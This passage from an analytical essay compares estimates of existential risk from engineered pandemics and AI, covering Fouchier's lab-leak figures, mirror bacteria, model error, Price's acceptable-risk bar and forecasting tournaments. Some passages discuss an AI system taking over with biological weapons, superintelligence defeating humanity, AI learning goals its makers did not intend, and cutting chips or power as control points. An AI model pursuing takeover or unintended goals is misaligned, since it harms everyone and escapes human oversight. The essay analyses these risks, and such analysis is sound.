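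Ord also describes the Soviet weapons programme, which at its height employed 9,000 scientists in more than a dozen secret laboratories. Thorstad objects that Ord leaves out how little it achieved. One weapons expert concluded that it never produced anything that would have changed the outcome of a battle. Ord suggests that states might build a pathogen able to threaten all of humanity as a deterrent, but he discusses this in only one sentence. States that want a deterrent can already build nuclear weapons. Ord also asks what will happen once so many people can create a pandemic that some of them belong to a murderous cult. Thorstad replies that a question is not an argument, and that Ord needs to show that the technology will give such people the means to kill everyone.

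In the comments, one reader objected that Ord's estimate covers the next hundred years, and that amateur biology may be far more dangerous in 2085 than in 2023. There can be no empirical support for this, the reader wrote, "because 2085 hasn't happened yet". The Soviet programme is similarly limited as evidence, because it had only the science of the 1980s. Another reader answered that evidence can still help. For example, researchers could check whether laboratory accidents became more common as DNA sequencing became cheaper, and extend the trend. This reader added that vaccines and protective equipment will improve too, so nobody can assume that attackers will gain more than defenders. The second reader expected the risk to rise but still found Ord's figure "ad hoc and opaque".

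The lack of a mechanism today is poor evidence that there won't be one in 2085, for the reason in the last row of the table. Thorstad therefore can't conclude from it that the risk is tiny, but this is no reason to choose 1 in 30 over 1 in 3,000. Thorstad also says that most experts are deeply sceptical, which is harder to establish. 80,000 Hours' *Reducing global catastrophic biological risks* agrees that there seems to be substantial scepticism, but adds that the balance of expert opinion is hard to assess.

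Snyder-Beattie has access to the withheld scenarios, and his views have moved partly in Thorstad's direction. In 2025 he told 80,000 Hours that the chance of a biological catastrophe that would threaten human survival was 1% to 3%. He described the dangers in general terms, such as a disease that spreads for years before it kills, as HIV does, or one that persists in the environment, like the fungal infections that have wiped out some frog species. In his later essay he says that the more he has learned, the less likely he thinks it is that a biological threat could kill everyone directly. He now expects most of the existential risk to come indirectly, for example from a pandemic that leaves too few people to rebuild industry, or from an AI system that uses biological weapons to take over. Thorstad could fairly reply that these indirect routes also need a mechanism.

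### A mechanism in the open

Since December 2024, biologists have had at least one worst case they can argue about in public. Adamala and colleagues published an explanation of how mirror bacteria might kill, and asked other scientists for evidence against their analysis. Most of the authors had been sceptical at first. A commenter on *Technical report on mirror bacteria* welcomed having a concrete example in a field that had seemed "cloaked in secrecy". Another replied that there had been earlier examples, such as myxomatosis, which killed 99% of rabbits.

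Publication let sceptics check the argument. *The Inverted Bacteria That Experts Think Might Kill Everyone* quotes David Manheim, who had put the risk at effectively zero but raised his estimate to around 10% after a close review. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT who had investigated the danger, wrote that he had "desperately wanted to be wrong". Others were not persuaded. In Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, the molecular biologist Andrew Ellington argues that mirror bacteria would compete badly with ordinary ones and wouldn't survive well. In Ornes's *No one’s sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, Ting Zhu, who makes mirror-image molecules, says that creating such an organism is far beyond present science. If Ellington is right, the danger is much smaller, whereas Zhu's objection mainly concerns how soon it could arise.

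Even the mirror bacteria scenario has gaps. The immunologist Ruslan Medzhitov warned in The New York Times (2024) that nobody can predict what will happen once mirror cells begin to mutate. Snyder-Beattie put the chance that a release would be catastrophic above 10% but was unwilling to go above 80%. Having a stated mechanism has narrowed the argument to questions that biologists can study, such as how well the bacteria would grow outdoors, but it hasn't settled whether a release would be catastrophic.

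*Technical report on mirror bacteria*, the report behind the paper, also considers whether publishing was safe. It argues that making such an organism within a decade would take an effort like the Human Genome Project, so a reckless group could hardly do it alone. The greater danger was that well-meaning scientists would do most of the work without realising the risk. According to Noema's *The Doomsday Organism*, George Church, one of the paper's authors, is less comfortable about what is already in print and thinks somebody "sufficiently mischievous" could start from it.

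### Nielsen's persuasion paradoxes

Nielsen describes three "persuasion paradoxes", general reasons why it is hard to argue well about existential risk. One is that the most convincing case for a danger would be a detailed, checkable account of how to bring it about, and publishing that account would create the danger. Nielsen's example is a cheap recipe for an antimatter bomb. Saying that a superintelligent system might discover such a recipe is much less persuasive than printing it, but nobody should print it. Nielsen sympathises with the investor who wanted more detail, but still thinks the vagueness is worth celebrating. Mirror bacteria are a partial exception, because they are hard enough to make that researchers could explain the danger without enabling it.

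Another paradox is that a warning can look mistaken because people acted on it. This may already apply to mirror bacteria. Snyder-Beattie put the chance of extinction from them at 1% to 2%, then lowered it to perhaps 0.25% after nearly all the scientists in the field turned against making them. If nobody ever makes them, a future critic could cite them as another false alarm.

The remaining paradox, which applies mainly to AI, is that any plan a human writer can describe in detail doesn't need superhuman intelligence. So even if the danger were real, nobody could tell a critic exactly how a superintelligent system would defeat humanity. Similarly, a beginner at chess can be sure of losing to a champion without being able to predict the champion's moves.

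But the beginner's confidence comes from the champion's record, and no superintelligent system has a record. Nielsen also points out that such a system couldn't break the laws of physics, so people can foresee some of its limits. Some stories about AI are therefore open to refutation, and it is fair to ask for the parts that don't require genius, such as how the system would get electricity.

Nielsen says that the paradoxes would hold even if the worries were "total baloney". The paradoxes explain why a good scenario might be missing, but we would also expect it to be missing if there were no danger. Treating the lack of detail as a sign that the threat is serious is the same kind of mistake as treating it as proof of safety.

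Nielsen breaks the problem into questions that people can consider without imagining the weapon. Is there a cheap and simple way to cause mass destruction that nobody has discovered? If so, could a superintelligent system find it, could people get around the system's safeguards to obtain it, and would anyone use it? Nielsen doubts that the answer to any of these is reassuring. Other people's intuitions differ sharply, especially about whether such a method exists, but they can see which question they disagree about.

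People can also prepare for a danger without knowing its details. *The four pillars* starts from the fact that any pathogen must enter the body to infect someone, most likely through the lungs. A reusable respirator that filters out 99% of particles should help against diseases that nobody has thought of, and 40 million respirators at $50 each would cost $2 billion. The nearest equivalent for AI is its need for chips and electricity, which Richards and colleagues count among the points where people can intervene. A government could cut off either one without knowing what a misaligned system was planning, but only while people still control the supply.

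## Calling a risk ludicrously low

Many people can imagine an engineered pandemic or an AI takeover but think neither is likely enough to matter. They are claiming both that the probability is tiny and that it is safe to ignore a probability that small. The second claim can be wrong even if the first is right. For example, a pilot may correctly estimate a one-in-a-thousand chance of engine failure and still be wrong to take off.

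### One pandemic in 33 billion years

In 2011 the Dutch virologist Ron Fouchier announced that his laboratory had altered H5N1, a bird flu, so that it could spread among mammals. H5N1 had killed about 60% of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. According to Undark's *The Challenges of Calculating a Lab Leak Risk*, Fouchier told a reporter that the new virus was "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". In 2014, after several safety lapses at its own laboratories, the US government paused funding for experiments of this kind. Scientists then tried to calculate the chance that a laboratory doing such work would start a pandemic in a given year, and their estimates differed by a factor of up to 40 million.

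Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, began with accident records. From 2004 to 2010, US laboratories reported four accidental infections at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level of containment. The records covered 2,044 laboratory-years (one laboratory working for one year), which gives a yearly chance of about 0.2%. Simple models of influenza gave a 5% to 60% chance that one infected worker would set off a global outbreak. Multiplying the two gives a chance of roughly 0.01% to 0.1% per laboratory-year. Past flu pandemics have infected 24% to 38% of humanity, and the new virus might kill anywhere from 1% to 60% of the people it infected, so the death toll would be between 17 million and 1.6 billion. (The paper prints 2 million to 1.4 billion, which doesn't match its own inputs.)

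Lipsitch presented these figures at a symposium that December. Rozell reports in *Assessing and Managing the Risks of Potential Pandemic Pathogen Research* that Fouchier replied, "I prefer no numbers rather than ridiculous numbers that make no sense." The next month, Fouchier published his own estimate in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*. He used the same accident records but adjusted them for the precautions at his laboratory in Rotterdam.

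| Input | Lipsitch and Inglesby | Fouchier |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental infections on record | 4 in 2,044 laboratory-years | Fewer than 1 in 70,000 person-years, since none involved a virus |
| Sealed cabinets, training, working in pairs | No change | Divide by 10 |
| Vaccinated staff | No change | Cut by 65% |
| Antiviral drugs after an exposure | No change | Cut by 80% |
| Chance of an infection per laboratory-year | 0.2% | 0.0001%, with ten staff |
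| Chance that an infection spreads widely, before precautions | 5% to 60% | 5% to 60% |
| Vaccine and drugs make the worker less infectious | No change | Divide by 100 |
| Quarantine | No change | Divide by 100 |
| Virus adapted to ferrets, not people | No change | Divide by 2 |
| Chance that an infection spreads widely | 5% to 60% | 0.00025% to 0.003% |
| Chance of a pandemic per laboratory-year | 0.01% to 0.1% | At most about 3 in 100 billion |

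A risk of three in 100 billion a year means one pandemic every 33 billion years. Fouchier called this negligible, since the Earth is only about 5 billion years old.

Part of the gap is legitimate, because Lipsitch and Inglesby were describing a typical laboratory and Fouchier an unusually careful one. But three of his factors, the 10 for containment and the two 100s, are round numbers with little data behind them. He admitted that nobody had measured the containment factor. Without those three factors, his estimate falls from 33 billion years to 330,000.

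Lipsitch and Inglesby, in *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”*, also objected to how Fouchier had used the records. He had left out bacterial infections but still counted the years worked by bacteriology laboratories. He had also taken zero viral infections in n years to mean a yearly rate below 1/n. The usual upper limit is 3/n, because at that rate there is still a 5% chance of seeing no infections. For 2,044 laboratory-years the limit is 0.15%, hardly lower than the 0.2% he was trying to replace. Viral infections had also occurred in or from high-containment laboratories in China, Singapore, Taiwan, Russia and the United Kingdom. CIDRAP's *The case against 'gain-of-function' experiments* (2014), an earlier reply to Fouchier, added that the engineered viruses would probably spread more easily than the bacteria in the records.

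He may be counting some precautions twice. Many workers in the accident records already had vaccines and prompt treatment, so the 0.2% is largely the rate at which infections occurred despite them.

The precautions can also fail together. Drugs and quarantine help only if somebody notices the exposure, and Rozell cites a study that put the chance of an escape going unnoticed at 5% to 15%. If 5% of infections in Fouchier's laboratory went unnoticed, the drugs, the quarantine and the reduced infectiousness would no longer apply to them. The risk could then be as high as 1 in 13 million a year, about 2,500 times his figure, even with all his other factors in place.

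Staff can also take dangerous material past every precaution by mistake. In three accidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), people removed such material from a high-containment laboratory because they believed it was safe. Sealed cabinets in one laboratory don't protect people in another who receive a mislabelled sample.

For his last factor, Fouchier argued that a virus adapted to ferrets would probably spread less well in people. This weakens one argument for the ferret experiments. Supporters had said that the results would help predict which viruses might cause a human pandemic, but the less ferrets resemble people, the less the results help with that. Fouchier added, fairly, that ferrets were still useful for studying how viruses travel through the air.

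### What a waiting time means

Lynn Klotz, a biochemist at an arms-control organisation, questioned the waiting times. By Fouchier's figures, his laboratory would have one accidental infection in a million years. In *Comments on Fouchier’s Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time for Escape*, Klotz (2015) pointed out that the chance of at least one infection during that time is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, or 63%. The first infection could come in the first year.

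Klotz thought the risk from the whole field mattered more than the risk from any one laboratory. If 30 laboratories work for ten years, the chance of at least one infection escaping is 45% at the rate in the accident records, and 0.03% at Fouchier's rate. Klotz accepted Fouchier's rate for the sake of argument, and assumed that an escaped infection had a 10% chance of causing a pandemic that would kill 140 million people. The expected toll is then 14 deaths per laboratory-year. Klotz wrote that no ethics board would approve a study with 14 potential deaths a year.

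Fouchier (2015), in *Reply to "Comments on Fouchier's Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time"*, answered that just over a handful of laboratories had done this work, all with rigorous precautions. He said that the CDC accidents had infected nobody, that Klotz gave no reason for the 10%, and that 140 million deaths was an apocalyptic figure far beyond past flu pandemics. In a longer response printed in NIH's *Combined Public Comments May 2015*, Klotz explained that the 30 laboratories included those studying viruses like SARS, and that the 10% came from published models. Klotz also argued that once a worker goes home with an unnoticed infection, the laboratory's precautions no longer matter.

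Most of this argument depends on the 10% chance of onward spread. Using Fouchier's own figure instead reduces the expected deaths from 14 to about 0.004. Klotz has the better case when an infection goes unnoticed, but Fouchier's is better when someone notices it.

Fouchier conceded to Lipsitch and Inglesby that the factor of 10 needed more analysis, that vaccines were not available for every virus such laboratories might study, and that biosafety measures could not stop someone from stealing a virus and releasing it. Rozell, reviewing the exchange, doubted that another calculation would settle it, because the two sides disagreed about what counted as evidence. Fouchier considered the CDC accidents irrelevant, while his critics thought they showed that the procedures he relied on can fail.

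The US government commissioned another calculation anyway, in the thousand-page report that David Thorstad cites because it doesn't discuss existential risk. Undark reports that it estimated one accidental infection from US influenza and coronavirus laboratories every 3 to 8.5 years, each with a 1 in 250 chance of causing a global pandemic. At those rates, the laboratories together would cause a pandemic about once every 750 to 2,100 years. The report describes any accurate estimate of the absolute risk as doubtful because there is so little data on human error. Its figure is still much closer to Lipsitch and Inglesby's than to Fouchier's.

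### The chance that the argument is wrong

Fouchier calculated how often a pandemic would start if his reasoning was right. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg proposed a formula that also allows for model error, the possibility that the reasoning behind a calculated probability is itself wrong:

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

X is the disaster, and A means that the argument is sound. The calculation produces P(X|A), the probability of the disaster if the argument is sound. P(X|not A) is the probability of the disaster if the argument is flawed.

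Suppose Fouchier's argument has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed. Suppose also that the yearly risk would then be 0.01%, the bottom of Lipsitch and Inglesby's range. The two parts are:

- Argument sound: 0.999 × 3 in 100 billion, or about 3 in 100 billion.
- Argument flawed: 0.001 × 0.01%, or 1 in 10 million.

The total is about 1 in 10 million, over 3,000 times the calculated figure, and nearly all of it comes from the second part. If Fouchier added another precaution and calculated 33 trillion years, the total would hardly change. He could lower it only by making the argument more reliable or by showing that the risk would be small even if the argument failed. A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is also generous to him, given how many objections he faced. If the chance were 1 in 10, the total would be 1 in 100,000.

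Nobody can measure either of the new inputs, and both are easy to choose badly. A flawed argument can have a true conclusion, or one that is only slightly wrong. If Fouchier's sole mistake was to overrate the drugs, the true risk might be five times his figure rather than three million times. P(X|not A) therefore has to cover minor flaws as well as fatal ones. Allowing for model error can also lower an estimate. Suppose someone calculates a 50% chance of an AI catastrophe, but the argument has a one in five chance of being unsound, and the risk would be 5% if it were. The overall risk is then 41%.

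Physicists have been overconfident about small numbers too. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003), the source of Adrian Kent's complaint about the 120 expected deaths, examines two safety reviews of a particle collider at Brookhaven in New York. The group that set the bound of 2 in 100 million for a ten-year run concluded that the collider would be safe for 500 million years. But if the risk were right at that bound, running the collider for that long would have a 63% chance of destroying the Earth. The group had misread a waiting time in the way Klotz warned about. The other group said that a bound of about 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error", and dropped the remark after Kent criticised it.

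Kent also noted that both groups' bounds rested on assumptions about how a hypothetical form of matter would behave, and that neither group estimated how likely those assumptions were. He wasn't arguing that the collider was dangerous. A bound is only an upper limit, and the real risk may be far smaller. Physicists also had theoretical reasons, which they generally found convincing, to think the disaster impossible. Kent deliberately left these aside.

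### Multiplying many steps

Fouchier's figure is so low partly because he multiplied many small numbers. The same method can produce very low estimates of extinction risk. A critic of Ord's *The Precipice*, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, divided each catastrophe into steps and estimated the probability of each step given that the earlier ones had happened.

| Engineered pandemic | Chance | AI | Chance |
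|---|---|---|---|
| A pathogen that could kill everyone is possible | 1% | AI surpasses people at nearly everything within a century | 50% |
| People become able to make it within a century | 10% | It gains the power to take over | 10% |
| Someone makes and releases it | 20% | It has a reason to | 10% |
| The public response fails in every major country | 10% | It kills everyone or keeps control for good | 10% |
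| Medicine fails too | 10% | | |
| All steps | 0.0002% | All steps | 0.05% |

The estimate for pathogens is about 17,000 times lower than Ord's, and the one for AI is 200 times lower. (Hadshar's list of AI estimates gives the AI figure as 0.0005%, apparently because someone read the decimal 0.0005 as a percentage.) The critic warned readers not to take the numbers very seriously, but thought they at least showed where the disagreement lay.

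The results depend heavily on how the critic turned words into numbers. The critic set "unlikely" at 10% and "very unlikely" at 1%, but 30% and 5% would also have been reasonable. The estimates would then be 0.027% for pathogens and 1.35% for AI, which are 135 and 27 times higher. The pathogen estimate rises more because it has more doubtful steps.

It is also hard to judge a late step as if all the earlier ones had happened. The critic's last step for pathogens is that medicine fails, after someone has released a disease able to kill everyone and every major government has failed to stop it. Such a disease would be unusually hard to fight, so medicine would probably fail more often than against an ordinary new disease. If the chance of failure is 60% rather than 10%, the overall risk is six times higher.

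Steps can also be linked because they depend on the same unknown fact. Suppose nobody knows whether AI is hard or easy to align, and both are equally likely. If it is hard, each of four steps towards disaster has a 90% chance of happening, and if it is easy, each has a 10% chance. Each step has a 50% chance overall, so treating the steps as independent gives a 6.25% chance of all four. But the chance of all four is 66% in the hard case and 0.01% in the easy one, which averages to 33%. Links between steps can also lower a risk, for example when a frightening failure at one step makes people more careful at the next.

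Another essay on the forum reached a low figure for AI risk by averaging. It collected people's estimates for each step towards a catastrophe from AI that nobody can control, and combined them into a large number of synthetic forecasts. The risk was below 1% in about a third of these and above 35% in 7.6% of them. The essay summarised the forecasts with the geometric mean of the odds, which gave a risk of 1.6%, whereas the ordinary mean was 9.65%.

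The geometric mean of two numbers is the square root of their product, so one very small number pulls it down a long way. A commenter showed how this can mislead. In their example, you have either a 1% or a 49% chance of winning a bet, and both are equally likely. Your overall chance is 25%, but the geometric mean of the odds gives about 9%. If you gain $80 by winning and lose $20 by losing, you should take the bet because you gain $5 on average, yet you would refuse it if you believed your chance was 9%.

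Commenters on both sides accepted that the geometric mean of odds can be a good way to pool several forecasters' opinions about the same event. They disagreed about whether the synthetic forecasts were such opinions or possible states of the world. The author only weakly preferred the geometric mean and cared more about the spread of forecasts than about any single summary. For deciding what to do, though, the commenter's case for the ordinary mean is stronger. The formula for model error also uses this kind of average, weighting each possibility by how likely it is.

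### How low is low enough

A low estimate that survives all these objections could still be too high to ignore. In a 2023 editorial, the journal *Nature* told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today" and called stories about existential risk fearmongering. The philosopher Huw Price thought the editors had missed a basic rule of safety. He writes in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) that the worse a possible disaster is, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it.

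When one kind of mistake is worse than another, institutions already take more care to avoid it. Emergency departments examine many people with chest pain who turn out to be fine, because missing a heart attack is much worse. Criminal courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting innocent ones. Price argues that missing a real threat of extinction would be far worse than a false alarm, so the burden of proof falls on people who want to dismiss the threat. He thinks *Nature*'s editors did not have nearly enough expertise to overrule the prominent AI researchers who were worried.

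Price uses commercial aviation as a benchmark. Airlines fly about 100,000 flights a day and have perhaps three serious accidents a year, or roughly one in 10 million flights. He calls this rate a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that could threaten the species. It is an upper limit because a plane crash kills a few hundred people, whereas a 1 in 10 million chance of killing everyone amounts to 800 expected deaths.

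Price doesn't say what period the limit should cover. If it applies to each year, the AI estimate from the critic of *The Precipice* is still 50 times too high to ignore, since 0.05% over a century is about 1 in 200,000 a year. The critic's estimate for pathogens, about 1 in 50 million a year, is below the limit. The XPT superforecasters' 0.01% for extinction from engineered pathogens is above it, at about 1 in 780,000 a year. So someone who thinks Ord exaggerates both risks enormously may still, by Price's standard, have to take one or both seriously.

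Kent's limit is far stricter. He calculated that being as cautious about global catastrophe as governments are about radiation would mean keeping the risk below about one in a million billion a year. The calculation assumes a high tolerance for risk and gives no weight to future generations. Even Fouchier's estimate is 30,000 times higher, though a pandemic would probably not kill everyone. Probably no one could show that a new technology is that safe, because the chance of a mistake in the safety argument would almost always exceed that limit.

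Price's limit is already hard to meet. Suppose a critic is 99% sure that AI could never threaten humanity, and thinks there would be a 1% chance of extinction if that were wrong. The critic's overall estimate of the extinction risk is then 1 in 10,000. To lower it to 1 in 10 million while keeping the same 1% chance, the critic would have to be 99.999% sure, and people are rarely entitled to that much confidence about a technology nobody has built yet.

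### Pascal's mugging

Taking tiny probabilities seriously can seem to justify almost anything. In the thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, a stranger asks for your wallet and promises to use magic to repay you a thousandfold tomorrow. You refuse because you think the chance of this being true is less than one in a million. The stranger then offers a trillion times the money. If you care only about the average payoff, some offer will be large enough to make you hand over the wallet, even though the stranger has given you no new reason to believe in magic.

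Price accepts that this worry is reasonable, because the possibility of a big enough disaster would seem to rule out any activity. He answers that people have to rely on experts to separate serious warnings from silly ones, and that the probabilities experts give for AI are far from tiny. The second answer is sound but limited. Nobody needs a special theory of small probabilities to worry about the 5% that the median AI researcher gave in 2023, but this won't persuade someone who thinks that estimate is itself silly.

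The mugger can always raise the offer, but an engineered pandemic or an AI system can kill at most the 8 billion people alive. Because the stakes are limited, a small enough probability makes the risk negligible. At one in a trillion, the expected toll is less than one hundredth of a death.

This defence is weaker for people who also count everyone who might live in the future. If extinction would prevent ten million billion future lives, a one-in-a-trillion risk of it is equivalent to 10,000 deaths, and anyone with an odd theory about the end of the world can demand attention. Concern about AI doesn't depend on counting future lives this way, but some arguments for putting AI ahead of all other problems do.

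### The cost of a false alarm

Price's rule sets out when to take a risk seriously, but taking it seriously can mean anything from funding some research to shutting down an industry. Emergency departments can accept many false alarms because an examination is cheap and fairly harmless, but they would need much better evidence before opening a patient's chest.

The table compares two responses, using invented costs and a value of $10 million per life. It includes only people alive now and assumes that each response would remove a tenth of the risk of extinction.

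| Response | Cost | Worth it if the risk is above |
|---|---|---|
| A research programme | $100 million | 1 in 80 million |
| A long pause in AI development | $10 trillion | 1 in 800 |

Someone who accepted the critic's 0.05% (1 in 2,000) would fund the research but oppose the pause. At the superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction from AI (about 1 in 260), they would support both. The result could easily change if a pause did less good than the table assumes, or if it delayed medicines that would have saved many lives. Price's low bar is therefore easy to defend for research and monitoring, but it doesn't justify a ban on its own.

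*Nature* also objected that talk of extinction takes attention away from harms AI is already doing. Price answers that good regulation has to deal with both, and that decisions made now can limit what is possible later. He grants that time and money are finite, but gives no evidence of how much attention to one concern reduces attention to the other. Repeated false alarms could also make people ignore a real one. Ord warns in *The Precipice* against exaggerating the risks, because people already tend to dismiss such claims as hyperbole.

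Caution about gain-of-function research means giving up whatever knowledge the experiments would have produced. Fouchier pointed out that natural flu pandemics have come about every 30 years, and thought the next one was far more likely to come from nature than from a laboratory. At that rate, the natural risk is about 3.3% a year. If the experiments made natural pandemics 1% less frequent, they would reduce the risk by about 0.03 percentage points a year. That would easily outweigh the danger of the experiments on Fouchier's figures, but it is within the range that Lipsitch and Inglesby gave for the risk added by a single laboratory.

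Lipsitch and Inglesby also argued that the money for these experiments could pay for other flu research, so only the benefit beyond what that research would provide should count. *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis, traces this position to codes for research on human subjects, which require that no safer method could produce the same benefit. Supporters replied that only the experiments could prove that a few mutations were enough to let H5N1 spread between ferrets. But Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who led the other experiment that started the controversy, agreed that scientists could do some of the research with safer methods, such as using less dangerous viruses. Where a safer method works equally well, scientists lose very little by choosing it, so the decision hardly depends on whether the risk is one in a thousand or one in a billion.

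### Judging without reliable numbers

Price's rule seems to require a probability to compare with the bar, and Narayanan and Kapoor deny that anyone has a reliable probability for extinction from AI. Price replies that people often have to act on rough estimates, because doing nothing is also a choice. His example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned that cold weather could make its seals fail. NASA's management said it aimed for a 1 in 100,000 chance of catastrophic failure, while engineers at the agency put the chance nearer 1 in 100. Nobody had run large trials, but NASA still had to decide whether to launch. Price admits that the shuttle engineers were in a better position than AI researchers, since they had designed the part that failed.

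If the probability is impossible to estimate, people who dismiss the risk cannot know that it is below 1 in 10 million. But ignorance alone is not a reason for alarm, because it applies equally to every invented danger, including the mugger's magic. A warning needs some specific support before even a low bar makes sense. For engineered pandemics there are recorded laboratory infections, and for AI, experiments in which systems learned goals their makers did not intend. This evidence is enough to distinguish these warnings from the mugger's, but it does not show that extinction is likely, and Thorstad would still ask for a mechanism by which such events could end civilisation.

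Kent suggested agreeing on an acceptable level of risk before anyone proposes a dangerous experiment, and having people with no stake in the experiment check whether it meets that level. The US government got an outside analysis of gain-of-function research, but Baruch Fischhoff, a risk analysis specialist who sat on an advisory panel for the review, told Undark that the report didn't explain what to do with its numbers. The year after the report appeared, the government resumed funding the research under new oversight rules.

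## How forecasts about both risks have been checked

The XPT's superforecasters gave AI a 0.38% chance of driving humanity extinct by 2100, and its AI experts gave 3%. Nobody could check these forecasts after an extinction, and survival would barely favour one group over the other, because the superforecasters gave it a 99.62% chance and the experts gave it 97%. If humanity survives, a person who trusted the two groups equally beforehand should then favour the superforecasters by 50.7% to 49.3%.

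Researchers check these forecasts indirectly, either by scoring the same forecasters on questions that can be answered within a few years or by testing a single step in the reasoning, such as whether AI helps an untrained person do laboratory work.

### What the tournament got wrong about AI

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scores forecasts on the 38 of the XPT's 172 questions that had answers by then. These questions cover AI, bioweapons, nuclear weapons and climate technology. Both groups expected much less progress in AI than occurred.

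| What AI systems achieved | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| The score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| The score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| A gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
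| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

How much this should raise trust in the experts depends on whether the four results count as separate surprises. If they do, multiplying the probabilities each group gave them yields about 1 in 500 for the experts and 1 in 32,000 for the superforecasters, which favours the experts by 65 to 1. But all four results came from language models improving faster than most people expected. If they count as one surprise, they favour the experts by only about 2.5 to 1.

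The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. They expected machines to capture 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, while the superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The true figure was 0.01 million. The experts were also further off on the price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity. In both fields, the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did. This made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology, so their better score on AI may reflect enthusiasm as well as knowledge.

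Both groups were much more accurate than a sample of the educated public. But individual forecasters were less accurate than two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. The rules did well partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events that did not happen. Someone who always predicts no change will fail to anticipate a catastrophe, even after being right every year before it.

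In the XPT, the correlations between participants' short-range accuracy and their estimates of the various long-term risks were all close to zero, so the accuracy scores give no reason to prefer the high estimates or the low ones. The scores might have been a weak guide anyway, because the most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, and skill at predicting short-range outcomes such as hydrogen prices may not carry over to predicting extinction.

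The results of the AI questions weaken one reason for low risk estimates, the belief that sufficiently advanced AI was a long way off. But an AI's gold medal in mathematics is no evidence about whether people could keep control of such systems, or how hard it would be to kill everyone.

The next batch of questions can be checked in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who has written a lot about superintelligence, will have said by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he has said so, the result will favour the experts by nine to one, but if he hasn't, it will favour the superforecasters only slightly (99% against 91%).

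### A threshold that AI passed years early

Forecasters made a similar mistake about AI in biology. For its 2025 study of AI and biological risk, the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 46 experts, most of whom knew both biosecurity and laboratory work, and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records. Both groups estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then estimated it again, assuming that AI had reached one of thirteen capabilities by early 2026.

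The experts' median started at 0.3% and rose to 1.5% for several of the capabilities, and the generalists gave similar answers. One of these capabilities was matching the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, whose questions are about what has gone wrong in an experiment. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median respondent expected AI to reach that level only after 2030. The institute then checked this, with help from the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, and found that OpenAI's o3 model already matched the best team in April 2025. AI had probably passed another of the thirteen thresholds too.

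By their own reasoning, the experts should now have put the risk at about 1.5% a year. The closest test of this is the later survey by Parry and colleagues, who asked 77 experts and superforecasters nearly the same question after the o3 result was public. The median answer was 0.3%. The respondents were mostly different people, some may not have heard about o3, and others may have been expecting AI companies to block dangerous requests. Even so, the 1.5% was probably too high. Someone who imagines AI beating virologists years earlier than expected is likely to imagine that much else has changed too, but very little else had changed when it happened.

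The experts expected the risk to fall back to 0.4% if safeguards were adopted, including a law requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders. In early 2026, Transformer reported that the United States had no such law, so this condition for the 0.4% forecast had not been met there. President Biden had ordered federally funded researchers to buy only from companies that screen, but President Trump replaced that order, and the deadline for a new framework passed without one.

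### Building an estimate from its parts

Righetti (2025) wrote *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* for GovAI, a research organisation that studies how to govern AI. The report covers only epidemics that a lone attacker or a very small group starts on purpose. Righetti estimated six inputs: how many people have various levels of scientific training, what share of them could do the laboratory work, how many of those the authorities would stop, what share would try in a given year, how likely an attack is to grow into an epidemic, and how many people would die.

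| | Without further AI help | If AI can coach people in laboratory work and planning |
|---|---|---|
| People who could engineer a virus | 89,000 | 981,000 |
| Chance of an epidemic per year | 0.15% | 1.0% |
| Range for that chance (90%) | 0.02% to 1.4% | 0.15% to 13% |
| Expected deaths per year | 2,000 | 14,000 |
| Reviewers' median chance per year | 0.1% | 0.6% |

AI coaching multiplies the number of capable people by eleven but the risk by only seven. Most of the newcomers would not have doctorates in laboratory biology, and Righetti thinks each would be much less likely than a capable biologist to attempt an attack.

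Righetti's 0.15% for lone attackers fits surprisingly well with other estimates. It would be half of the experts' 0.3%, which also covers accidents and attacks by states. The US government's review of gain-of-function research put the chance of a pandemic from accidents in American influenza and coronavirus laboratories at roughly 0.05% to 0.13% a year. Together, Righetti's estimate and the review's come to roughly 0.2% to 0.28%, which leaves about 0.02% to 0.1% for everything else.

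But these estimates aren't fully independent, so the wide ranges are a better guide to how much anyone knows. Righetti drew partly on a forecasting survey, and the six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the report knew its figures when they gave their own.

The historical record cannot narrow these estimates much. If the yearly chance is 0.15%, the chance of 50 years without such an epidemic is 93%. If the yearly chance is 1.4%, the top of Righetti's range, it is still 49%, so 50 years without one would be unsurprising in either case. Records of smaller attacks also don't help much because, as Steph Batalis of Georgetown University told Transformer, there have been fewer than a couple of dozen in history. With so few cases, it is hard to tell whether a lack of knowledge is what stops people from carrying out attacks.

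### An experiment with 153 beginners

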